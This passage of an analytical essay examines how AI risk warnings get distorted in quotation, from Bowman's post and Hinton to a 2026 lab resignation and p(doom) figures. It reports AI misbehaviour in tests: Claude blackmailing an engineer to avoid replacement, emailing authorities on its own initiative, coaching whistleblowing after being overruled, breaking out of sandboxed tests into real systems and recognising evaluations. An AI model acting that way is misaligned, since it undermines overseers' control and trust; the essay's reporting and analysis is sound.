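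The post had none of this. It also used the word "you", so readers pictured Claude watching them at their own desks. Ben Hyak, who runs an AI monitoring startup, told his followers that Claude would "CALL THE POLICE or LOCK YOU OUT OF YOUR COMPUTER" when it caught them doing something illegal. He had broadened egregious immorality to anything illegal and changed the relevant systems to the user's own computer. The police were less of an invention, since Anthropic's system card mentions emails to law enforcement.

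VentureBeat wrongly called the behaviour a "feature", as if Anthropic had built it on purpose. It then corrected this near the top of the article, but further down the article still refers to Anthropic's "stated policy and feature".

Bowman deleted the post because people were pulling it out of context. His replacement began with the conditions, an "unusual but not super exotic" style of prompting and unlimited access to tools. He added that the behaviour was "not possible in normal usage", which was an overcorrection. Anthropic reports in the system card that Claude took similar, somewhat less extreme actions under subtler instructions. It also advises users to be careful with prompts that invite bold action, which suggests that ordinary customers could trigger the problem. Bowman may have meant people chatting with Claude on its website, but he didn't specify. According to VentureBeat,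 the critics weren't reassured.

The uproar also lacked any comparison with other models. In an automated check for surprising, high-impact actions across 414 audit conversations, Anthropic found 58 cases for Claude Opus 4 and 45 for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. *Claude 4 You*, a LessWrong post about the release, reports that outsiders soon got models from OpenAI and xAI to do the same thing. Anyone who switched to a rival because of Bowman's post probably gained very little.

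### Hinton's reason for leaving Google

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped start the current boom in AI, had a milder complaint. On 1 May 2023 the New York Times published an article by Cade Metz about Hinton's departure from Google. Hinton tweeted the same day that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". He said he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

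Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, compared the article with Hinton's tweets. Metz doesn't seem to have got any words wrong, and he had reported Hinton's view that Google was a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year. Hinton was objecting to a motive that readers might infer. Someone then took Hinton's correction as evidence that the Times was garbage. Hinton replied that the Times had great reporters, that he had perhaps overreacted, and that he was "just correcting a nuance".

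Other outlets made larger changes. The Verge, summarising the interview, wrote that a part of Hinton regretted his life's work. In the headline of Prakash (2023), *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, published by Fortune, he regrets it without qualification. The headline also combines two separate remarks by giving a reason for the regret, "because it can be hard to stop" bad actors. Hinton had also told the Times that he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, so his feelings were much more mixed than the headline suggests.

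Hinton's correction still spread well, appearing the next day near the top of DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He had posted it within hours, while reporters were still writing the story, and it was three sentences long. Yudkowsky's two notes ran to more than a thousand words, so a journalist would have had to summarise them and might have distorted their meaning.

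### Schneider's double ethical bind

Climate scientists had these problems decades earlier. In 1989 Discover magazine quoted the climatologist Stephen Schneider on a conflict he saw in his job. As scientists, he and his colleagues had a duty to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". As human beings, they wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, and that required public support and a lot of press coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios", he said, along with simple, dramatic claims that mention few of their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to find the right balance between effectiveness and honesty, and added, "I hope that means being both".

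Critics usually quote the part about scary scenarios and stop before that last sentence. Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world* reproduces one such version, ending at the word "honest". The remark then reads like permission to trade honesty for attention.

The economist Julian Simon went further in the March 1996 newsletter of the American Physical Society. In a passage reproduced by DeSmog, a site about climate misinformation, he argued that some forecasts of disaster are "knowingly exaggerated or false". As proof he quoted Schneider as saying "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said.

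The newsletter gave Schneider space to reply. He reported that Simon had admitted the false sentence to the editor after the issue was printed, but that the "correct quote" Simon then offered was still only part of the original. Schneider had explained the context to Simon in person during a television debate, months before the article came out.

Articles were still correcting the record long afterwards, including Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005), ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) and Loder's *Sorry Stephen* (2010). All of them printed the full passage, but that didn't settle the matter. According to *The Schneider Quote*, the full text made it easy to see that Schneider was attacking soundbites. The first commenter at Crooked Timber saw "no substantial differences between the cut up quote and the original".

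That commenter was partly right, because Schneider did say "we have to" and mentioned no alternative in the passage. According to Times Higher Education, he later described that part as a tongue-in-cheek caricature of dealing with the media. Readers will find it very hard to recognise a caricature in print when the speaker includes himself in it and gives no sign that he is joking.

He had made the same point more carefully in a journal a year before the interview. In *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988* (Schneider, 1988), he observed that promoting concern in the media "usually means offering few caveats and uncertainties". This describes how the media work, without recommending the practice. He also held that scientists who promote a view should openly admit the values behind it. His critics either didn't know about this earlier version or disregarded it.

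### Whether a formal venue would have helped

Remarks can also lose their qualifications when they first appear in edited or formal publications, so researchers would not solve the problem by keeping off social media and turning down interviews. Yudkowsky's airstrike passage appeared in Time, an edited magazine, with the entire argument around it. Reporters also treat formal documents much as they treat posts.

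In the best-known test in the Claude Opus 4 system card, Claude acted as an assistant at a fictional company and learned from emails that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails implied that the new system was more capable and shared its values. Anthropic explains that it built the scenario to leave Claude only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When Claude had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

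One resulting headline was Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). It is accurate but omits that the testers had removed every alternative. Fortune (2025) did include the two options. It also kept the word "early" when it reported that an outside group, Apollo Research, had advised against releasing an early version of the model. Without that word, the advice would have read as a warning about the finished model. Anthropic believed that the finished model behaved much like others on the market, although it had no results from Apollo's tests on that version.

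Goldman (2025) discussed the same results in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, and wrote in her headline that people also deserve to understand what such behaviour means. A system card can explain this, but few people will read more than a hundred pages to find the explanation.

Researchers who publish a study may still be interviewed about it. In July 2026, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) covered research in which Claude, after a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive had rejected its concerns, coached an employee on how to blow the whistle. The report included Anthropic's statement that these weren't real incidents. The most quotable line came from the lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, who told the Bureau that "this is clearly an example of AI out of control".

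Qualifications can even disappear inside a formal document. In the section on whistleblowing, Anthropic mentions the milder actions that Claude took under subtler instructions. In the summary some 20 pages earlier, it omits them and adds that the extreme behaviour arises "in narrow contexts". VentureBeat quoted the summary, as did the programmer Simon Willison on his blog. Omitting the milder actions made the finding look safer than it was.

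Authors can't control which sentences other people quote, whatever the venue, but a formal venue keeps the full text available. After Bowman deleted his post, anyone could still look up Anthropic's findings in the system card, and a company spokesperson pointed to it when VentureBeat asked about the backlash. Schneider's defenders had a harder time, and Crooked Timber relied on a reader for the exact reference to the Discover interview.

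Keeping quiet has risks too. Schneider warned in 1988 that scientists who avoid the public leave others to explain the science, and that some will do so in ways those scientists dislike. He thought scientists who refused to try would be partly to blame.

### Wording that survives quotation

Researchers can do a good deal with wording alone, wherever they publish. The main precaution is to write each sentence as if it will travel by itself, with the most important caveat inside the claim. Willison warned that the model "will actively snitch on you" if your instructions tell it to take the initiative and you then behave terribly. This is shorter and cheekier than Bowman's post, yet it contains the condition that Bowman left out. Bowman could have written something like this:

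> In a test at a made-up drug company, where we'd told it to act boldly, Claude found evidence of fraud and emailed the regulators.

The past tense matters here because "found" and "emailed" describe one event, whereas "will" predicts what Claude does to everybody. There is also no "you" for readers to apply to themselves.

A caveat needs to be hard to cut from the sentence. Yudkowsky included one, but his last six words make a complete and memorable sentence without it, so the reporter could quote them alone. "Building superhuman AI with today's methods would probably kill everyone on Earth" is harder to cut, because the condition is the subject of the verb. Anyone who drops it has to supply a new subject, which is misquoting rather than trimming. Yudkowsky might find "probably" too weak, as he had called everyone's death "the obvious thing that would happen". A hostile editor can get round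 any wording, but most people who shorten a quotation are only trying to save space.

Schneider recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. He asked people to imagine a region's summer weather as a roll of dice with 120 faces, on which greenhouse gases replace some of the cold faces with warm ones. Hot summers become more likely, but one hot summer can't show that the dice are loaded. The uncertainty is part of the image, so anyone who repeats the image repeats the uncertainty too. Yudkowsky compared humanity facing a hostile superintelligence to a ten-year-old playing chess against a top computer program, and the child loses every time. That suits Yudkowsky, who has few doubts about the outcome, but a researcher who puts the risk at 10% would need a metaphor that involves chance.

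Schneider also urged scientists to separate what can happen, and how likely it is, from what to do about it, which depends on people's values. Yudkowsky put a forecast and a military policy in one article, and much of the reaction was to the airstrikes. The forecast might have got a better hearing on its own. He had a reason to combine them, since he thought people who wanted to stop AI development deserved to hear "honestly, what it would take".

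Schneider's other remedy was to publish at several lengths, from editorials to articles to books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them. Researchers can now link to a longer text, such as the one the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used to clarify his own probabilities of catastrophe. A link helps people who are already inclined to check, but those who see a screenshot can't follow it, so it can't replace a caveat in the sentence itself.

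These precautions suit written posts much better than live conversation. Bowman could have fixed his post with five more minutes and a colleague's opinion. Someone on a podcast has to get the sentence right the first time, and can at best rehearse the two or three claims that would do the most damage if clipped. Even careful preparation can fail, as it did for Schneider, who had carefully written out his thoughts before he spoke to Discover.

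## The September 2026 resignation posts and their reception

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026 in a thread of seven posts on X, which began the largest test so far of an informal warning. Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns from a huge amount of text. He had spent about three years on this kind of research, mostly at OpenAI.

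### Seven posts and a reply

Coxon opened by writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He expected that superhuman systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In the third post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that many executives sounded calmer in the press than in private.

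Coxon criticised his two employers for different things. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected any rival to be less careful. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes his suggestion that fixing the problem might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Coxon ended the thread by appealing to other lab researchers to call for different conditions.

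Evan Hubinger replied that evening. He quoted the third post, wrote that "Jacob is correct" and added, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track to" find one.

Hubinger endorsed only the claim that people who build AI fear it could kill everyone. His phrase "trying its best" suggests that he disagreed with the claim that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly. Readers who saw only "Jacob is correct" could easily have thought he accepted the whole thread.

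He also said that current models pose a low risk. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that his concern was superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build ever more capable successors. This important qualification isn't in the post that tens of millions of people saw.

### What colleagues and the company said

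Several other researchers supported Coxon within two days. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years. He said that concern generally increases with seniority, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

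Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, described the worry as common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, wrote that it was "literally my day job to think about how to stop that". Jason Wolfe at OpenAI didn't know what probability he would give "literal extinction", but he found the pace of development "frankly terrifying" and thought humanity would need luck to come through it well.

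Paul Christiano, who was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation that week, wrote the most careful of these warnings. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Axios quotes the conditions he attached. If developers build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and if that happens, "most people could die".

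These posts are good evidence that the fear is real and fairly widespread inside the labs, but they are a poor measure of how many employees share it, because those who thought Coxon was talking nonsense had less reason to post. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks many lab employees share Coxon's views but isn't sure they are a majority.

Anthropic responded later than its staff did. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) noted on 9 September that the company had not responded. A spokesperson then said that Anthropic had "always been transparent that AI will bring both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks", that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, and that it supported a "lawful, verifiable" way for companies to pace their releases together. In the reported statement,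 the spokesperson neither supported nor disputed Hubinger's number.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September, when he published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* quotes him calling the speed of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down". On 13 September he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

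Coxon and Amodei agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon also thought the last stage of the race shouldn't start "from a private company's Slack". Under Amodei's plan, as paddo reads it, Anthropic would decide its own pace and invite evaluators to watch. Karpf (2026) makes a similar objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and asks whether the industry should police itself.

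### Ten per cent by 2030

On 10 September the website Auton AI News ran the headline *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, which combined Coxon's date with Hubinger's probability. Coxon had given no probability, and Hubinger's came with a different date. The article itself reports the two claims separately and correctly (Chen, 2026), so anyone who read past the headline could have spotted the mistake.

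Other headlines were more accurate. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) has the right speaker and time frame but omits "more than". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* includes "more than" but omits the time frame. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) keeps Coxon's "could" but presents his report of what AI developers believe as his own claim.

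| Version | Whose view | How likely | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's third post | People building AI | "Could" | End of the decade |
| Hubinger's post | Hubinger | More than 10% | Within ten years |
| Maxwell, headline | An Anthropic researcher | 10% | Within ten years |
| CBS News, headline | An Anthropic researcher | More than 10% | Missing |
| Forlini, headline | Coxon | "Could" | 2030 |
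| Chen, headline | Coxon | 10% | 2030 |

None of the four headlines mentions that Hubinger considered current models low-risk, although Maxwell's article does.

If the chance of extinction is the same every year, the merged headline more than doubles the risk that Hubinger's number implies. A 10% risk over ten years leaves humanity a 90% chance of surviving the decade. The end of 2030 is about 4.3 years after Hubinger's post, so the chance of surviving until then is 0.9 to the power of 0.43, or about 95.6%, and the chance of extinction is about 4.4%. For the headline to be right under the same assumption, Hubinger would have had to put the ten-year risk at about 22%.

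Readers can't work out Hubinger's estimate for 2030 from what he wrote. The constant rate is only an illustration, and he probably wouldn't accept it. He thinks current models pose little risk and fears what their successors may become, so he presumably expects the yearly risk to rise. If it rose steadily from zero and added up to 10% over ten years, the risk by the end of 2030 would be only about 1.9%. If he expected recursive self-improvement to go wrong very soon, most of his 10% could fall before 2030. He also said "more than" 10%, so all of these figures should be higher.

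The coverage also dropped qualifiers. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did "not yet" have a plan and was "not clearly" on track to find one. Chen's article puts "no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" in quotation marks, but Hubinger didn't write those words. The Next Web took care to call his number a personal estimate and not a measurement, but said the company was "not on a path" to a plan. Christiano's conditions also became less clear. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports his fear of losing control, then gives "Most people could die, he added" its own paragraph.

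The thread format caused some of the trouble. When Zeteo reproduced Coxon's third post, it had 24.1 million views, while the first had well over 100 million. Most people who saw the accusation therefore never reached the third post, let alone the remedy. Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million views, more than the post it answered.

### Why this resignation spread

Researchers had previously resigned from AI companies with much the same message, but far fewer people noticed. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the reach of three resignations.

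| Researcher | Left | Date | Warning | Views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | Labs are "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million within days |

By 13 September, paddo had counted 169 million views for Coxon's first post, about 28 times as many as Leike's. The comparison is rough because Sharma's figure covers only 48 hours, and one person who scrolls past the same post three times can count as three views on X. But differences in counting would not explain a gap this large.

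Coxon's standing probably doesn't explain the gap. Leike had been one of OpenAI's most senior safety researchers, while Coxon had been at Anthropic for about four months and didn't work on alignment.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against the AI industry over data centres. Opposition first became a majority view in February and March 2026, according to polls by several organisations. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly wasn't a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, had moved to pause or restrict construction. An audience that already distrusts AI companies is more likely to share an insider's post calling them reckless.

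This explanation fits the dates, and could mean that Sharma's warning had little effect because he resigned slightly too early. But people who worry about their electricity bills don't necessarily worry about extinction. The July intrusion into Hugging Face, which Forlini and Lambert both mention, seems at least as important, because it gave the public an example of AI agents doing something nobody had asked them to do. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which had dried out by September. The public had both grievances by then, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

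Coxon also had help from the press. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before the thread went up, and three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher who warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert thinks Coxon probably told some AI safety groups in advance and asked them to amplify the thread. He considers this normal and doubts that anyone involved expected the result. Coordination can help a post spread early on, but many well-organised campaigns never reach a hundred million views.

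The explanation paddo prefers is that senior insiders confirmed the story. When someone resigns in protest, the company usually stays silent and readers have only that person's word. This time Hubinger agreed within hours and gave a number. Borrowing a term from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, paddo calls this a *preference cascade*, in which people reveal an opinion they have hidden once they see others doing so, making it safer for the next person. One of paddo's examples doesn't fit, because Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his call for "extreme caution" two days before Coxon resigned.

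Lichtenberg offers a less flattering possibility, the *availability cascade*, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In an availability cascade, a belief seems more plausible the more often people encounter it, which leads more people to repeat it. The process needs no new evidence and can amplify true and false claims alike. A hundred million views therefore don't make Coxon more credible than Sharma, whose similar statement drew about a million.

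A related idea is the *information cascade*, in which people reasonably copy others instead of using their own judgement. Suppose people say in turn whether they think a warning is true, and each has only a weak hunch. The first two say yes. The third has a hunch that it is false, but says yes because two people have already said so. The fourth now sees three votes for yes, although the third vote contained no independent judgement. In this way, very wide agreement can grow from two early opinions that may have come first by chance.

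Preference cascades and availability cascades both produce a sudden crowd of people saying the same thing, but in a preference cascade they already believed it. There is good evidence that many AI researchers did. More than a thousand lab employees had signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow AI development, and Nolan points to a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. The researchers' agreement therefore deserves some weight as evidence. An availability cascade is more plausible for the general public, because most people who shared the thread had no way of checking it. The thread's view count is therefore almost worthless as evidence.

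### The response in politics

Politicians reacted within about two days, and their responses didn't divide neatly by party. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, promised legislation to pause AI development and invited other senators to a briefing. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, responded by promoting the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to establish oversight of advanced models. In Britain, the former Treasury minister Darren Jones called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. He wrote that some people feared "the end of humanity" and others saw only "marketing hype", but that governments must step in "either way".

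Some of this was already under way. Sanders had been drafting his bill before Coxon resigned, so the thread didn't prompt it. The seven posts still had a considerable effect, because they gave legislators a reason to talk about their proposals and an audience that would listen.

Other officials were hostile. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop" and described the thread as everyone's fears gathered in "one well-written tweet". The Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic and was moving its classified work to other suppliers, so he was not a neutral judge. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, took the warning as a reason to act against Anthropic, writing that its planned share sale must stop until somebody had investigated the whistleblower's claims.

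### Whether Coxon offered evidence

Sacks's word "whistleblower" fit Coxon only loosely, since a whistleblower normally reveals something. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, complained that Coxon was "not revealing non-public information" about either company. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that "terrible policy" would result. Forlini agreed that Coxon should have produced emails or screenshots, or named particular decisions that went wrong.

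The complaint applies more to some parts of the thread than to others. Coxon's claim about what AI developers believe needed witnesses more than documents, and several came forward under their own names. But his claim that neither company was acting responsibly needed examples. In an interview reported in Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried about what would happen later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. That is a reasonable argument about incentives, but people who read "neither company is acting responsibly" probably thought he was describing something he had witnessed.

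Forlini was less fair in saying that Coxon didn't tell people what to do, because he had proposed a temporary ban on improving models, though not until the sixth of seven posts. She also thought his vagueness might help other researchers speak without feeling that they had to prove everything first.

Coxon could have cited public evidence in the thread. He told Wired that the Hugging Face intrusion had helped persuade him to speak. Anthropic had disclosed three cases in July in which Claude broke into real systems during tests that should have had no internet connection, and it reported a fourth in the week he resigned. Experts disagree about what these incidents mean. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that they have "generally been security incidents", which people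 know how to work on. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne was more worried about thousands of agents working together, because existing defences are designed for human attackers, who need sleep.

In July, Anthropic blamed the break-ins mainly on operational mistakes. After the fourth break-in, it wrote that the faulty tests had made the break-ins possible, but that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to act. This change in emphasis supports Coxon's view that such incidents are more than ordinary security failures. It doesn't show that they lead to extinction, which would take several further steps.

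### Whether the warning was marketing

The timing made people suspicious because Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and warning that a product might end the world makes it sound extremely powerful. According to Axios, people widely saw Hubinger's post as either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or a "calculated dose of fear marketing".

Coxon had a good answer in his own case. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had also accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, so he was probably not trying to promote it.

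His former colleagues still at Anthropic were in a weaker position because they could profit from the sale. Drake Thomas, who works there, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of surviving. Zeteo's writers asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once the sale had made them rich. Marks's remark that senior employees worry more doesn't settle the matter either, since they usually know more and own more shares.

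The marketing theory still explains the facts badly. A company that had planned the campaign would presumably have had a statement ready, and Anthropic had none on the first day. In a planned campaign, its head of alignment science would not have told investors that the company lacked a plan for the central technical problem of its business. Some investors may have found the warning exciting, but Anthropic could have impressed them in less damaging ways. The posts led a presidential adviser to demand a halt to the share sale and led the AI researcher Gary Marcus to call for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products.

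If someone did hope to profit, that would be a reason to discount their word, but it wouldn't make the danger smaller.

### Newport's and Lambert's objections

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport called the rhetoric "brazen, anti-humanist, and, quite frankly, deranged". In his view, Anthropic's staff had announced that they were building what they considered a weapon of mass destruction, probably couldn't keep it from going off, and had no interest in stopping.

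Newport then tried to say what Hubinger must have meant. He explains that an AI agent is an ordinary program that prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out and repeats the process. Millions of programmers use such agents without trouble. He thinks the danger comes from a narrow class of agents that companies equip with hacking tools, strip of safeguards, leave unsupervised for days and program never to give up. He says the companies could stop building these agents and lose almost no revenue. He expects them to cause serious harm but doesn't believe they could become superintelligent.

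This proposal would be useful if it addressed Hubinger's fear. But Hubinger had said that current models pose a low risk and that he was worried about their successors, so Newport was answering a claim Hubinger hadn't made. Newport's headline also presents Hubinger's warning as a threat. Hubinger was describing an outcome he wanted to prevent, not saying what he would do unless he got his way. He also didn't say in his post that Anthropic had no interest in stopping.

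Newport's moral complaint is harder to answer. If you think your industry has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, you need an excellent reason to keep working in it. The usual reason is that less careful competitors would carry on anyway. Coxon rejected this reasoning by leaving. It may be correct, but every company in a race can use it, including the reckless ones.

The technologist Bryan Cantrill thought it irresponsible to spread such fear among the public. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, endorsed that criticism and also objected to putting a number on the risk.

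Lambert accepted that Coxon was sincere but was unhappy with the result. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes other dangers seriously, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and AI-assisted biological weapons. He feared that people who want to build AI faster would now dismiss all safety work as the product of "mass delusion", leaving a "very narrow path" for anyone who believes in the risks but doesn't expect extinction. He also worried about open models, which anyone can download and run. He expects that a serious attack using one would bring severe restrictions in the new climate, although defenders need open models too.

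He also disputes the reasoning behind the fear. AI systems are now superhuman in some areas, such as mathematics, but remain weak in others, and human organisations slow everything down. He therefore expects AI to speed up AI research much less than the labs expect. A reader replied that the Hugging Face intrusion had already shown a substantial risk of losing control at current abilities, without any recursive self-improvement. The reader also doubted that the current wave of security problems would be temporary, since an attacker needs only one weakness that defenders have failed to fix.

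Lambert predicted polarisation among people who work on AI, not between political parties, so the agreement between Cruz and Sanders doesn't count against his prediction. The early reactions give it some support. Newport called for action against the companies, Michael called the warning a doom loop, and the security experts who wanted better oversight without panic got far less attention than Coxon or Hubinger.

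### After the first week

In interviews, Coxon supplied some of what the thread lacked. He told CNN that he was frightened less by what models can do now than by the idea of AI being used to "make itself more intelligent", which is close to Hubinger's distinction. He told Axios that models recognise when they are being tested, and that this has become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He also criticised the labs' "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which he thought helped them justify pushing ahead. These arguments are better than most of those in the thread, but they reached people who already had an opinion of him.

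By December 2026, the clearest lasting changes were in what Anthropic said. A warning that began as a social media post now had a counterpart in a legal document. The risk factors in the company's share-sale filing "include the end of humanity", according to the headline of a 26 October article listed on Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page. The posts may not have caused this, since companies have to tell investors about serious risks and Nolan had predicted in September that existential ones might appear. Risk factors also protect a company against lawsuits, so including one is weak evidence of what the directors privately believe. But unlike a post on X, it is a statement that lawyers have checked and Anthropic can't delete.

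There was much less sign of a slowdown. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as the year before. Much of that acceleration probably came before September, so it doesn't show that the company ignored Coxon, but it means the race he had resigned over was moving faster than a year earlier, even two months after Amodei publicly agreed with him.

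## Stating a personal probability of catastrophe

Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10%. This is a *personal probability*, a number for how strongly someone believes something. An insurer who quotes a 10% chance of a car crash has counted crashes among similar drivers, but Hubinger had no past extinctions by AI to count. His figure means that he thinks the catastrophe is more likely than drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten.

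Other people can check a personal probability of catastrophe only in limited ways. They can test whether it is consistent with the speaker's other beliefs. Someone who gives human extinction a 10% chance and catastrophe of any kind a 5% chance has made a mistake, because extinction is a catastrophe. Others can also compare many of the speaker's past forecasts with what happened. But a speaker can pass both tests and still be badly wrong about extinction.

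### What a p(doom) figure leaves out

A p(doom) figure is definite only if it specifies an event, a deadline and any conditions. In September 2025 Dario Amodei told a summit in Washington that "there's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly", as quoted in *The doomsday mirage* (2026), an article in the student newspaper The Observer. His statement has no deadline, and things could go really badly without anyone dying. The Washington Times (2026) later described the figure as the chance of "catastrophic consequences", including loss of human control, severe job disruptions and dangerous misuse. Mass unemployment would be terrible, but it isn't an existential risk. Quoting 25% as Amodei's probability of extinction may overstate his fears several times over.

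Shane Legg was clearer about the event and the timing. In an interview quoted in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, he put the chance of human extinction "within a year of something like human-level AI" at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". This is the risk once human-level AI arrives, so working out the risk by 2030 also requires knowing when he expects it to arrive. Alexander Kruel's emailed questions in 2011 had blurred the distinction between these two risks. The width of Legg's range is probably more informative than either end.

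"Doom" can refer to many different outcomes. The essay *Varieties of doom* compares it to an onion, with some layers less bad than death and some worse, and criticizes people for switching between layers, which makes them seem to agree more than they do. Two researchers who both say 30% may be estimating different things if one means that everyone dies and the other means a permanent dictatorship.

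### Paul Christiano's many numbers

In 2023 Paul Christiano said on the podcast Bankless that he saw "something like a 10-20 percent chance" of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die, and perhaps "a 50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Al-Sibai reported both figures in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*. Her headline used the top of the 10-20 percent range.

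Christiano found that people were misreading numbers he had given on a podcast, so he published a list of separate probabilities. By *AI takeover* he meant a world governed by AI systems that don't share our values or care much about helping us, which need not involve anybody dying. By *powerful AI* he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete, and by "most humans" he meant more than half. His three main figures were:

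- AI takeover: 22%, made up of 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that those systems build.
- Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI: 20%, of which 11% is due to takeover and 9% to other causes, such as more destructive wars.
- Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI: 46%.

These three overlap, though they look like incompatible answers to one question. Splitting them into outcomes that can't happen together shows how one person can hold all three.

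| Outcome | Chance | Takeover? | Most people die? | Future ruined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI takes over and most people survive | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| No takeover, but most people die | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| No takeover, most people survive, future ruined another way | 15% | No | No | Yes |
| None of these | 54% | No | No | No |
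| **Total for each column** | 100% | 22% | 20% | 46% |

The table covers only deaths within ten years, so a takeover that killed most people later would fall in the second row. Even so, more than half of the ruined futures Christiano had in mind leave most people alive. His examples of other ways to ruin the future include a permanent dystopia and humanity driving itself crazy.

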